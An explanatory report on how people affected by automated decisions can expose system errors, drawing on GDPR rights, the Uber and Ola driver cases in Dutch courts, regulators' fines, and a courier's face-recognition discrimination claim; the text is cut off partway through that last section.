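# Affected people as a source of error detection for deployed AI systems

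## How affected people can reveal a system's errors, and the rights they use

Companies and public bodies now let software make many decisions about people, such as which courier gets the next delivery, what a taxi trip costs, whether a loan application succeeds and when an account closes. In employment, the use of software to assign, price, monitor, rate or end people's work is called algorithmic management. It is common well beyond gig work. A 2024 European survey, cited by Gaudio and Nogarede in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond* (2025), found that algorithmic management influences the work of 42.3 per cent of workers in the EU. Systems that make decisions about people make errors, and the people affected sometimes discover them before the operator does.

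Suppose a ride-hailing driver opens the app before a morning shift and finds her account closed for "suspected fraud". The message doesn't include a trip or date, and when she writes to support, she gets the same text back. This is a deactivation, the suspension or closure of a worker's platform account, and it stops her earning there. She knows she committed no fraud, but the platform doesn't. Only the platform has a record of the signal that triggered the closure and the other drivers it flagged. Finding the error requires information from both sides, and neither can easily get the other's.

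The driver is an affected person, meaning anyone whose pay, work, access or treatment depends on a system's output, whether or not they use the system. Other examples are a patient whose consultation is written up by the hospital's software and a loan applicant whose bank buys a credit score. An error-detection channel is any route by which knowledge of a fault reaches someone who can correct it. Affected people are one such channel, and their knowledge differs from what better-established channels provide.

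Tests before release depend on what the testers think of. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This happens mostly before release and, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, it draws on selected groups rather than everyone the system will affect. Operators' own monitoring covers far more cases. Anthropic's Clio, for example, sorts chat transcripts into clusters and has a language model label them, so that the company can find uses it had not anticipated. But a wrongly closed account can look just like a rightly closed one in a platform's log. Some managers also seem not to know what data their systems use. In an OECD survey of EU firms, 69 per cent said that their algorithmic tools processed no personal data about workers, which Gaudio and Nogarede think very unlikely. Binns, Stein and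 colleagues (2025) note in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* that outside auditors usually see only a system's public behaviour, and so often cannot tell what data a company holds on people or how it scores them.

### Three kinds of fault

Suppose the fraud detector flagged the driver because she took a long detour round a closed bridge. The flag is a wrong individual output. Her evidence about the bridge and the platform's record of the trip are enough to show that it was wrong, and a human reviewer can correct it if they have the authority and information to change the decision.

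A harmful pattern across many outputs is harder to see, because each output may look defensible individually. Dai and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a bank whose loan algorithm rejects financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. To detect this, someone would have to compare many cases and know something about the applicants the bank accepted. A single bad experience, however severe, does not show that the system has a problem.

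A rule can also be at fault when the software runs as its designers intended. The rule may be unlawful, or it may differ from what the operator tells people. If the law requires a human check before a platform closes an account and the platform has none, the fault exists even if every closed account belonged to a fraudster. Accuracy figures don't reveal this kind of fault, but it can be found by comparing the rule, or the traces it leaves in people's data, with the law or the company's own description.

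A single deactivation may involve all of these at once, and fixing one can leave the others in place. If the platform reopens the driver's account, it has corrected an individual output, but the signal that wrongly flagged a detour as fraud is still running.

### From a harm to a correction

For an affected person's experience to change a system, it has to get through several steps, and it can fail at any of them.

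The person must first notice the harm. Anyone who depends on an account will notice its closure, but a shortfall of two per cent in a week's pay is easy to overlook. The person must then attribute the harm to the system. Our driver might blame a malicious passenger, a lost connection or herself. Next she must report it to the platform, a union, a regulator or a court, and people who need the work may prefer to keep quiet. The share who do report is the reporting rate, and nobody has good figures for it in this field. In Bavaria in 2024 there were fewer than five workplace data-protection complaints per 100,000 workers, according to Gaudio and Nogarede. The number of actual violations is unknown, so this is not a reporting rate, but it is very low for technology this widespread.

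Someone then has to combine the reports, to find patterns that no single report shows, and verify them. Dai and colleagues say this could be done by the operator, an organisation that uses the product (such as a hospital), or an outside body such as a non-profit or a government agency. The choice matters because an operator that collects complaints about itself also decides what happens to them. Dai and colleagues know of no such public mechanism for AI systems in mainstream use. Finally, the operator must correct the system, not only the individual case. Reopening an account is easy and usually ends the complaint, so the operator has little incentive to go further.

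The losses multiply. In the table below every number is invented, including the 1,000 wrongful deactivations at the start.

| Step | Share that gets through | People left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful deactivation | | 1,000 |
| Notices the harm | 90% | 900 |
| Attributes it to the system | 50% | 450 |
| Reports it | 20% | 90 |
| Someone aggregates and verifies the report | 1 in 3 | 30 |
| The operator corrects the system | 1 in 5 | 6 |

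Six cases in 1,000 lead to a correction of the system. The other 24 verified cases may well end with a reopened account and an unchanged detector. Doubling any one of the shares would double the number of cases that lead to a correction, but some shares cannot double. For example, almost everyone already notices a closed account. The share who report the problem could double, because four in five of those who blame the system never report it.

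The operator's view is misleading too. If the platform closed 20,000 accounts over the same period, it received complaints about 0.45 per cent of them, and its managers could easily conclude that the detector hardly ever errs, although its error rate in this example is 5 per cent. Deactivation is a favourable case for detecting errors because the harm is so plain. If the harm were instead a small underpayment that only 5 per cent of people noticed, and the other shares stayed the same, the number would fall from six people to a third of one.

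Even the few reports that get through in the table can help many people, because correcting a shared rule also protects those who never complained. The number of reports therefore matters less than what they have in common. Reports are much better at exposing one large common cause than many small ones. If one bad signal caused all 1,000 closures, 30 verified reports are probably enough to find it. If 200 unrelated glitches caused five closures each, the same 30 reports average 0.15 per glitch, and nearly all of them will look like isolated bad luck.

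### What the GDPR gives and what it withholds

Attribution and verification both require information that the operator holds. In the EU, the main legal means of getting it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR protects people whatever their employment status, which makes it attractive to platform workers. A driver whom the company treats as self-employed can rely on it without first suing to establish that she is an employee. Four of its articles are the most relevant here.

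Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, lets people demand a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds on them. Where the organisation takes automated decisions, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences for the person. Courts in much of continental Europe have no general procedure for forcing an opponent to hand over documents before trial, and workers have used access requests as a substitute. An employee in a dispute over unpaid hours, for instance, can ask for the digital record of her shifts. Gaudio and Nogarede, drawing on expert reports from ten EU countries, count access among the few GDPR rights that people enforce at work with some success.

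For years it was unclear how much "meaningful information" must contain. The leading answer is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the case papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, the firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, and it disclosed a score that indicated very good credit. CK could see that this explanation did not fit the refusal only because she had both. If the Austrian court's suspicion was right, the firm had misdescribed its rule.

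An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the firm should disclose the formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. CK could have used that list to test the explanation. The Court of Justice instead held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a bare formula nor an account of every computational step satisfies that right, but it may be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The firm also had to explain why its two results differed, and could not use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse.

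The Court ruled that a company withholding information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person sees. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. The ruling is a gain for people like CK, but it came more than five years after an Austrian court first found that the firm had broken the law.

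Article 15 is limited as a way to find faults because it gives people their own data and an explanation of their own case, but does not show how the system treated everyone else. Binns and colleagues add that one person's file may not show collective effects, and that the company chose what to record and how to categorize it. They propose that many people make requests and pool the answers.

The right may also become narrower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would let companies refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was exploiting the right for purposes other than data protection. A trade union institute found that employers could use this against workers gathering evidence for a dispute (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). The package is not yet law. The member states agreed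 their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but the European Parliament was still debating the package in mid-November.

Article 20, on portability, covers less data than Article 15. It entitles people to receive data in a machine-readable format, which helps anyone who wants to combine hundreds of files. But it applies only to data that the person provided, and only where the company relies on consent or a contract to process it. On the usual reading, that includes a driver's trips and locations but not a fraud score that the platform calculated, which would be more useful to someone trying to explain a deactivation.

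Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Where the company relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. Contesting here means challenging the outcome through an internal appeal, a regulator, a tribunal or a court.

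Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a member of staff took part, the company can argue that the article does not apply. It can also argue that it owes no explanation of the logic under Article 15, which guarantees one "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. Companies therefore have good reason to say that a human was involved, and the dispute becomes whether that person really decided anything. The UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* shows that this assessment must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. In the EU, the proposed Omnibus would loosen the contract exception. At present, a company's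 claim that it needed automation is weaker if a human could have decided equally well, but Turki writes that under the proposal this would no longer be enough to defeat the claim.

Even when it applies in full, Article 22 protects one person against one decision. An operator can argue that a cut of a few pence on a single trip is too small to qualify, even if the same cut affects many trips. People also seldom use the article, and Gaudio and Nogarede found hardly any enforcement of it outside platform work.

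Article 80 is the closest thing in the GDPR to a collective right. Its first paragraph lets a person mandate a non-profit body to complain on their behalf, provided that the body has public-interest aims and is active in data protection. The second paragraph lets member states allow such bodies to complain without a mandate. This would work very well for complaints about harmful patterns, because nobody whose income depends on the operator would have to put their name to one. Few states have taken up the option. France did so expressly, and the Netherlands and Poland allow something similar in other ways. It is also unclear whether trade unions qualify as representative bodies. France includes them, Italy excludes them, and most countries' laws are vague or do not address the point. In Belgium, the regulator refused to let an organisation use individual mandates to combine several people's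 complaints into one action.

As a result, Article 80 has played almost no part in employment disputes, and organisations instead coordinate requests by individuals. For example, UNI Global Union, an international federation of service unions, and the Austrian privacy group noyb helped Amazon warehouse workers in several countries make access requests. The EU's newer Platform Work Directive gives some information rights directly to workers' representatives. However, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that on the day before the deadline of 2 December 2026, only three of the 27 member states had adopted the laws the directive requires.

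## Uber and Ola drivers in the Dutch courts

In 2020 drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, an Indian firm, began to test these rights in the Amsterdam courts. Most of the drivers worked in the UK, but both companies controlled the drivers' data from the Netherlands. Some drivers wanted to know why Uber had closed their accounts for fraud. Others wanted the records and the logic behind their ratings, trips and pay.

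Two linked organisations backed the drivers: the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), a British trade union, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers get their data from platforms. James Farrar has led both. He and Yaseen Aslam, the union's president, were also the lead claimants in a UK case against Uber. The UK Supreme Court ruled in that case in February 2021 that Uber drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage. The Amsterdam litigation grew partly out of the same dispute. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that drivers in two of the cases wanted their data to prove an employment relationship, partly by showing how much the software controlled them.

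In the longer term, Worker Info Exchange planned for workers to receive their own data and choose whether to add it to a data trust, a pool that the organisation would manage on their behalf, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*. Worker Info Exchange's December 2021 report *Managed by Bots*, based on access requests to several platforms, argued that companies were using the language of fraud prevention to manage performance. In March, the union ADCU had already said this about Uber's deactivations, arguing that an accusation of fraud lets the company avoid the procedure an employer must follow when dismissing someone for poor work. If so, a system could correctly flag drivers who cancel many trips but wrongly label them as fraudsters.

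### Two opposite results in 2021

The drivers won their first ruling by default on 24 February 2021 (Zwenneblog, 2022), when the Amsterdam District Court decided a claim by six drivers and Uber did not appear. Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* reports that the court found the deactivations were "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" and ordered Uber to reinstate the drivers within a week. One London driver, Abdifatah Abdalla, said that Uber had accused him of sharing his account after the app detected two sign-in attempts from different places. A month later, Transport for London revoked his private hire licence, so he could not drive for Uber's competitors either.

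Uber called the judgment "automatic and not considered" and said it would contest it. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, answered that bailiffs had served the summons at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters (ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021)). Because Uber did not appear in court, the ruling is weak evidence about how its system worked. A Dutch court that hears only one side normally grants the claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded, so the court had not examined how Uber reached its decisions.

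The same court ruled in three contested cases on 11 March. One, brought by three drivers from the UK and one from Portugal, concerned deactivation. According to a summary by the law firm De Clercq, Uber replied that its software only raised alerts, that a specialised team then investigated, and that two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to Gellert and colleagues, the drivers did not contest this explanation, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore held that people had made the decisions and that Uber did not have to explain the logic of its software. Within 15 days, the court had reached opposite conclusions about Uber's deactivations, each time because one side had not contested the other's version of events.

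In the other two cases, the court distinguished between access to data and an explanation of the logic applied to it. Ola had to give drivers their "fraud probability score" and "earnings profile", but in most respects it did not have to explain how its systems used them, because the drivers had not shown that the effects on them were significant enough for Article 22. However, for a system that deducted money from drivers when it classed a ride as invalid, Ola had to disclose the main criteria and the role of each. Gellert and colleagues believe this was the first time a court in Europe had recognised a right to an explanation of an automated decision under the GDPR.

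Uber had to give drivers their rating for each trip, with passengers' identities protected. It was allowed to blur the start and end points of trips. Worker Info Exchange objected that drivers need those locations to check whether a fare was right.

The organisation's other, more fundamental objection was that the court expected drivers to show that a decision was automated before they could demand an explanation of it, even though the company held the evidence. A driver with a closed account and a two-line message has no way to know whether anyone at the company looked at the case.

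The court rejected Uber's argument that drivers who coordinated their access requests were abusing data protection law. ADCU reports that the ruling confirmed the right of unions and other third parties to set up a data trust, which would let them combine workers' records.

### From a fraud flag to a closed account

The drivers appealed, and this time they disputed Uber's account. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided all three cases on 4 April 2023. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre counts four drivers in the deactivation case, six in the case about access to Uber's data and three in the Ola case. Some summaries mix up the first two groups with each other or with the six drivers who won by default.

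The deactivation process, as it emerged from the litigation, ran as follows.

1. Uber's detection software, called ERAF, applied dozens of rules to records of drivers' activity. One of them looked for abuse of cancellation fees. It used the number of cancelled rides for which the driver had received a fee, the number of rides the driver had performed, and the ratio of cancelled to performed rides over a given period.
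2. If the figures looked disproportionate, the rule produced a signal of possible fraud. Uber could temporarily block the account at this point.
3. The signal went to a risk team in Krakow. Uber's protocols told the staff there to look at other facts as well as the software's information, and to confirm or rule out fraud.
4. If two members of the team agreed, Uber closed the account permanently.
5. Uber told the driver by message that the decision was final. Three of the four messages did not specify what the driver had done.

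Steps 3 and 4 are very important because a signal like the one in step 1 cannot establish fraud. A driver who waits outside a football stadium, where people book a car and then give up and walk to the train, might collect many cancellation fees and complete few rides. So might a driver who accepts trips and stalls until the passenger cancels. The three numbers may be identical for both drivers. To tell them apart, someone would have to look at where each car went after the booking, or ask the driver.

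The Court of Appeal was not convinced that anyone at Uber had done this for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and there was no sign that it had contacted these drivers or let them give their side (BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*). It had also left the reviewers' qualifications unclear, TaxiPoint reports. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". It also noted the lack of examples or numbers of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the deactivation appeal.

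On these facts, the court held that software alone had made the three decisions and that Uber had breached Article 22. Barristers at Fountain Court Chambers note that this overturned the 2021 finding. The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed him before the deactivation, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

The judgment rests on what Uber failed to show. The drivers did not prove that the Krakow team approved every flag, and they could not have done so from their own files. The most useful figure would have been the share of flags that reviewers rejected, which Uber, rather than the drivers, could have produced. Rejecting 30 in every 100 would have shown that the reviewers were exercising some judgement. If they rejected none, either the software was never wrong or the reviewers were agreeing with it by default, and rechecking a sample of cases could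 establish which.

An interview is also a limited test of human review, because it shows that the driver could speak but not that the interviewer understood the signal or would have overruled it.

### What Uber and Ola had to disclose

The Court of Appeal went well beyond the 2021 rulings. It held that assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud could all count as automated decisions, a list that Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, also gives. The companies therefore had to explain:

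- for Uber, why it had deactivated three of the four drivers, how its "batched matching" system pairs passengers with drivers, how its upfront pricing system sets the price of a trip, and how it arrives at average ratings;
- for Ola, how it used the fraud probability score and the earnings profile, and how it allocated trips.

The legal researcher Ljubiša Metikoš writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) that the companies had to name the factors they had taken into account and give their respective weights "at an aggregate level". The explanation had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision, which required more detail than a general description of the software but less than its code.

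Drivers had also asked for portable data, and the court ruled that a PDF did not count as machine-readable, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Ola appeal. PDFs are easy to read but hard to combine.

The court denied the driver whom Uber had interviewed an explanation of the logic because the decision about him was not automated. It also read Article 15 narrowly for everyone, holding that the right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions with serious effects. Metikoš thinks the wording "at least in those cases" leaves room for a wider right, and notes that the Austrian data protection authority granted one in 2020 for a decision that was not fully automated. He is concerned about the common case in which software largely determines a decision that a person formally makes, because the affected person needs an explanation just as much there.

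In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap a little. In a case about the German credit agency Schufa, it held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A fraud score that a reviewer nearly always follows looks similar, although Uber both produced the score and carried out the review.

### The trade-secret dispute

Uber also argued that the information contained trade secrets about how it detects fraud, and that disclosure would help people evade its checks and give competitors an advantage. The concern about evasion has some merit, because a dishonest driver who knew the exact ratio that triggers a cancellation flag could stay just below it.

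The Court of Appeal rejected the defence on two grounds. The Article 15 exception Uber relied on limits the right to a copy of one's data, but not the right to know about automated decisions. Even if secrecy could justify withholding some information, Uber had not shown that withholding all of it was proportionate. Metikoš reports that the court thought Uber and Ola could protect their secrets well enough by giving partial information.

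On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had told two of the three successful drivers more about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the automated part of the decision. Uber again argued that the deactivations had not been automated. Judge Dudok van Heel wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving an insight into its business model. She ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, plus €4,000 for each further day that it did not comply, and declined to cap the total. These details come from ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, which quotes the ruling but presents the winning side's account.

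For the remaining driver, the court found Uber's explanation, the cancellation-fee rule in step 1 above, clear and "for the time being, sufficient". The explanation is useful evidence on the trade-secret argument because Uber named the three quantities without publishing the threshold. A driver who receives such an explanation can check the counts against her own trips and explain the cancellations, but she still cannot judge whether her ratio was unusual, because that depends on other drivers' records.

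In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice defined a sufficient explanation much as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had. It also added a procedure for secrecy claims, under which a judge could have read Uber's detection rule before deciding how much of it the drivers needed. The Amsterdam drivers had no such procedure. The Court of Appeal had told Uber that it could not withhold everything, but Uber still chose what to hand over first, and the drivers had to go back to court to show that it was not enough.

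### The French complaints and the Dutch fines

On 12 June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed a separate complaint with the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 21 Uber drivers. Another 151 joined later. CNIL passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The first Dutch decision gives the number of drivers as 172, but later official notices give it as 171 or "more than 170".

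That decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), fined Uber €10 million. It is dated 11 December 2023, and the regulator announced it in January 2024. It concerned how drivers could request their data, and it shows how a company can formally offer a right and still make it hard to use. In the app, drivers had to go from the menu to "Help", then "Account and app issues", then "Legal concerns", then through two more screens and a login. Uber replied that an average driver could find the form without trouble, even if it took six clicks.

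Drivers who got that far received CSV files, plain-text tables in which commas separate the values. In France and the Netherlands the comma is also the decimal sign, so a spreadsheet program may not open such a file as a table, and Uber did not explain what to do if that happened. The notes explaining the values were in English. Uber pointed out that French drivers must take an exam that includes basic English. The regulator answered that a candidate can make up for a bad English mark with good marks elsewhere, and that basic English would not be enough to understand the notes.

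Uber argued that CSV, unlike PDF, allows further analysis of the data. That suits an organisation that wants to combine many drivers' records, but a driver who receives a CSV file without instructions may be unable to make sense of it. The regulator objected only to the lack of instructions, not to the format.

Uber had made some changes before the fine. In February 2022 it introduced a "Privacy Center" in the app, which the regulator accepted as ending the violation concerning the form, and it later added an explanation of how to open the files. In its decision, the regulator also criticised Uber for giving vague information about how long it kept data and where it sent them. But better forms help only people who know their rights. In a survey the regulator published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they could ask for human intervention in an automated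 decision, according to PPC Land.

The same complaint led to a €290 million fine in July 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards. A third fine, of €824,990,000 in August 2026, concerned deactivation. The regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had closed accounts without any human involvement, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings (CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)). The fraud signals included apparent detours to inflate a fare and trips that a driver seemed to have accepted without meaning to complete.

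Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a human reviewed every permanent account closure for fraud, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing the 126 it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and the regulator has not published a number for those. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and as of October 2026 there was no final judicial decision. Uber is also fighting the two earlier fines.

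The 2026 fine and the Court of Appeal's ruling concern different steps. The court dealt with permanent closures for fraud, which Uber's staff had at least nominally reviewed. The regulator's finding on fraud concerns the earlier temporary block, which involved no human. The fine therefore does not confirm the court's ruling or show whether the review in Krakow was generally as empty as it appeared to be in those three cases.

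Drivers' organisations have since gone from seeking information to seeking compensation. In 2026 Stichting WIE International, a Dutch foundation, brought a collective claim against Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries, over how the company allocates rides and uses algorithms to set pay. The foundation's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* states that its estimates of lost earnings use trip data from access requests. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing its own class action.

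### Which faults the drivers proved

The clearest finding is that Uber's procedure was unlawful. The Court of Appeal found that Uber had made three decisions with serious consequences for drivers without real human review, and had then wrongly refused to explain them. The regulator reached a similar conclusion about the temporary blocks, though Uber has appealed.

The three drivers won without anyone proving that a particular fraud flag was wrong. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide whether any of the drivers had cheated, because Article 22 applied either way. Even if one of the three had collected dozens of fees by stalling until passengers cancelled, Uber would still have had to involve a person and explain the decision. The driver whom Uber interviewed lost because a human took part, but he may still have been innocent, since humans also make mistakes.

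Uber's failure to explain is only slight evidence of a weak case. A company that could easily show that a driver had committed fraud would have had a reason to do so, if only to avoid a penalty of €4,000 a day. But Uber might have refused as a matter of policy even with a strong case, because it feared thousands of similar requests.

The cases of four drivers who chose to sue cannot establish a harmful pattern, because they don't show how often the software was wrong. Measuring the error rate would require the number of drivers flagged, the number cleared on review and an independent check on a sample of the rest. None of this information became public in six years of litigation and investigation, even though the French complaint gave the regulator access to far more than any driver's own file.

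The remedies address the faults that the drivers proved. They give some drivers an explanation and require Uber to have a person review the software's decision before closing an account. Neither the appeal ruling nor the fine required Uber to check whether the cancellation rule worked well. Uber could comply by hiring careful reviewers while the rule kept flagging the driver outside the stadium.

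## A courier locked out by a face check

The Amsterdam drivers won without having to show that Uber's fraud software was wrong about them. Pa Edrissa Manjang had a simpler complaint. In 2021 Uber Eats closed his account, telling him it could not verify that he was the man in his selfies, though he knew he was.

Manjang, who is Black and of African descent, began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire on 29 November 2019. At that time the app did not regularly ask couriers for selfies, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. In 2020 Uber introduced a check that used Microsoft software to compare a courier's selfie with their profile photo, to check that the person working was the account holder or a registered substitute. Manjang later complained that he had to photograph himself several times a day.

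*Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2022) records the messages that followed. At 9.13 pm on 30 April 2021, Uber emailed Manjang that it had suspended him permanently for sharing his account "on multiple occasions". Shortly before midnight it gave another reason, a failed face check. He replied that the accusation was false and that the algorithm looked racist. The next morning Uber repeated its decision, now citing "continued mismatches". Manjang asked for a human to review the photos. An agent called Ken answered that Uber would never discriminate, that nobody would phone Manjang and that the decision stood.

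On 1 October 2021 Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (treating someone badly for complaining of discrimination). His union, the ADCU, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, helped pay for it. Uber had restored his access two weeks earlier but had not sent him a message to say so.

### How a face check rejects the right person

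A one-to-one face check asks whether two photos show the same person. The software finds the face in each photo, turns it into a list of numbers and compares the two lists to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the person passes. The system's owner chooses that threshold as a matter of policy, as Grother explains in *Face Recognition* (2026).

The software can make two kinds of error. In a false match, photos of two different people score above the threshold, which could let a stranger work on the courier's account. In a false non-match, two photos of the same person score below it, and the courier fails the check. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the software wrongly rejects. Suppose the threshold is 0.60, and a courier's selfie scores 0.82 in daylight but 0.58 in a dim hallway, where he fails the check. Lowering the threshold to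 0.55 would let him through but would also let through more strangers.

A false non-match is more serious for a courier than for someone unlocking a phone, because the courier has to pass the check repeatedly and someone counts the failures. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US standards institute NIST, once said that a false non-match "might be merely an inconvenience" because a second attempt usually solves it, which is a fair description of unlocking a phone.

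According to Uber's records, Manjang went through 43 checks in under eight months. If the false non-match rate is *p* and the checks are independent, an honest courier's chance of passing all 43 is (1 − *p*)^43. The table applies this formula to 10,000 honest couriers, using invented error rates.

| False non-match rate per check | Couriers wrongly rejected at least once | Couriers wrongly rejected at least twice |
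| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 420 | 9 |
| 0.5% | 1,940 | 200 |
| 1% | 3,510 | 690 |

At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, the software recognises the right person 199 times out of 200, but still rejects almost a fifth of these couriers at some point. Under Uber's rules at the time, a second recorded failure (last column) closed the account unless the courier appealed successfully. Doubling the error rate to 1 per cent makes a second failure about three and a half times as likely. A rule that counts failures can therefore turn a moderate difference in error rates between two groups of couriers into a much larger difference in how many lose their work.

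The real numbers would look different. Uber sent computer rejections to three human reviewers, who presumably caught some of the errors. The checks are also not really independent, since a courier with a poor profile photo will tend to fail repeatedly. Failures would therefore be concentrated among fewer couriers, each of whom would fail more often.

### Measured differences between groups

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose results tables date from March 2025, compares error rates by age, sex and origin for the algorithms that developers submit. To compare false matches, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people wrongly match overall. The rate can still vary widely between groups. In an example that Grother presented in June 2026 for men aged 20 to 35, an algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and 1 in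 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, roughly 15 times the rate.

This striking difference concerns the opposite error from the one Manjang complained of, and would make it easier for a stranger to pass as him. False non-matches, the error he complained of, depend much more on photo quality, and NIST gives poor lighting of people with dark skin as one example of a cause. NIST measures false non-matches by comparing airport immigration photos with good portraits, whereas couriers take selfies, often outdoors and after dark.

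A US government study of selfie checks is closer to a courier's situation. Nearly 4,000 volunteers tried five commercial products that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reports that two products worked equally well for all groups and two did poorly for at least one group. The fifth rejected 53.1 per cent of genuine users. One product rejected Black volunteers and people with darker skin more often than other volunteers.

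Tests of a British police facial recognition system, made public in December 2025, found false positives for 0.04 per cent of white subjects, 4 per cent of Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent of Black subjects at one setting, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That system searches a database for a face, so its rates are not comparable with those of a one-to-one check.

None of these tests measured Uber's system, which had its own software, threshold, photos and reviewers. Results from one system are a poor guide to another, because products sold for the same job in the US study ranged from equally accurate across demographic groups to almost useless. The tests do little more than make Manjang's suspicion reasonable.

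### Uber's changing explanation

In its defence, filed in November 2021, Uber gave a different account from the one in its messages. Manjang had chosen a computer check 36 times and passed every time. He had chosen human review the other seven times and failed once, on 1 December 2020, when reviewers decided that his selfie did not match his profile photo. Uber asked him to register a substitute, but he did not, and the failure stayed on his record. Then, on 28 and 29 April 2021, the times and places of four login attempts suggested that more than one person might be using the account.

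Uber explained the connection only later. The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2023) describes a rule Uber called McFly, which closed an account after four such login flags if the courier had previously failed a face check.

If this account is accurate, Manjang was right that Uber had wrongly rejected his face, but the mistake was made by people rather than software. He blamed the software because Uber's messages pointed to it. When Uber re-examined the December selfie, it concluded that the photo was dark but "likely did match". The people who rejected it had the same problem with lighting that NIST describes for software. Grother thinks software is far better than humans at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the humans are tired, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar demographic group.

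Under the McFly rule as Uber described it, the four login flags would not have closed the account without an old, probably mistaken face-check rejection, although Uber wanted to keep the face check and the flags separate. The judge treated the closure as an automated decision, though Uber argued that it was not fully automated because humans had carried out the earlier face check.

After the settlement, Uber said that its system "includes robust human review" so that it does not make decisions about someone's livelihood "in a vacuum, without oversight". This is hard to reconcile with how Manjang's complaint was handled. His messages never reached the team responsible for reviewing deactivations, which Uber attributed to human error. The support staff who answered him could not see the face-check records, so they lacked the information to correct the mistake. Uber could not establish what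 review, if any, had taken place.

### Why he could not prove it

Manjang needed no data to know that the selfies were his. Like any courier who wrongly fails a face check, he could see at once that that particular result was wrong, whereas a driver accused of fraud over a pattern of cancellations may have to reconstruct weeks of trips to understand the accusation.

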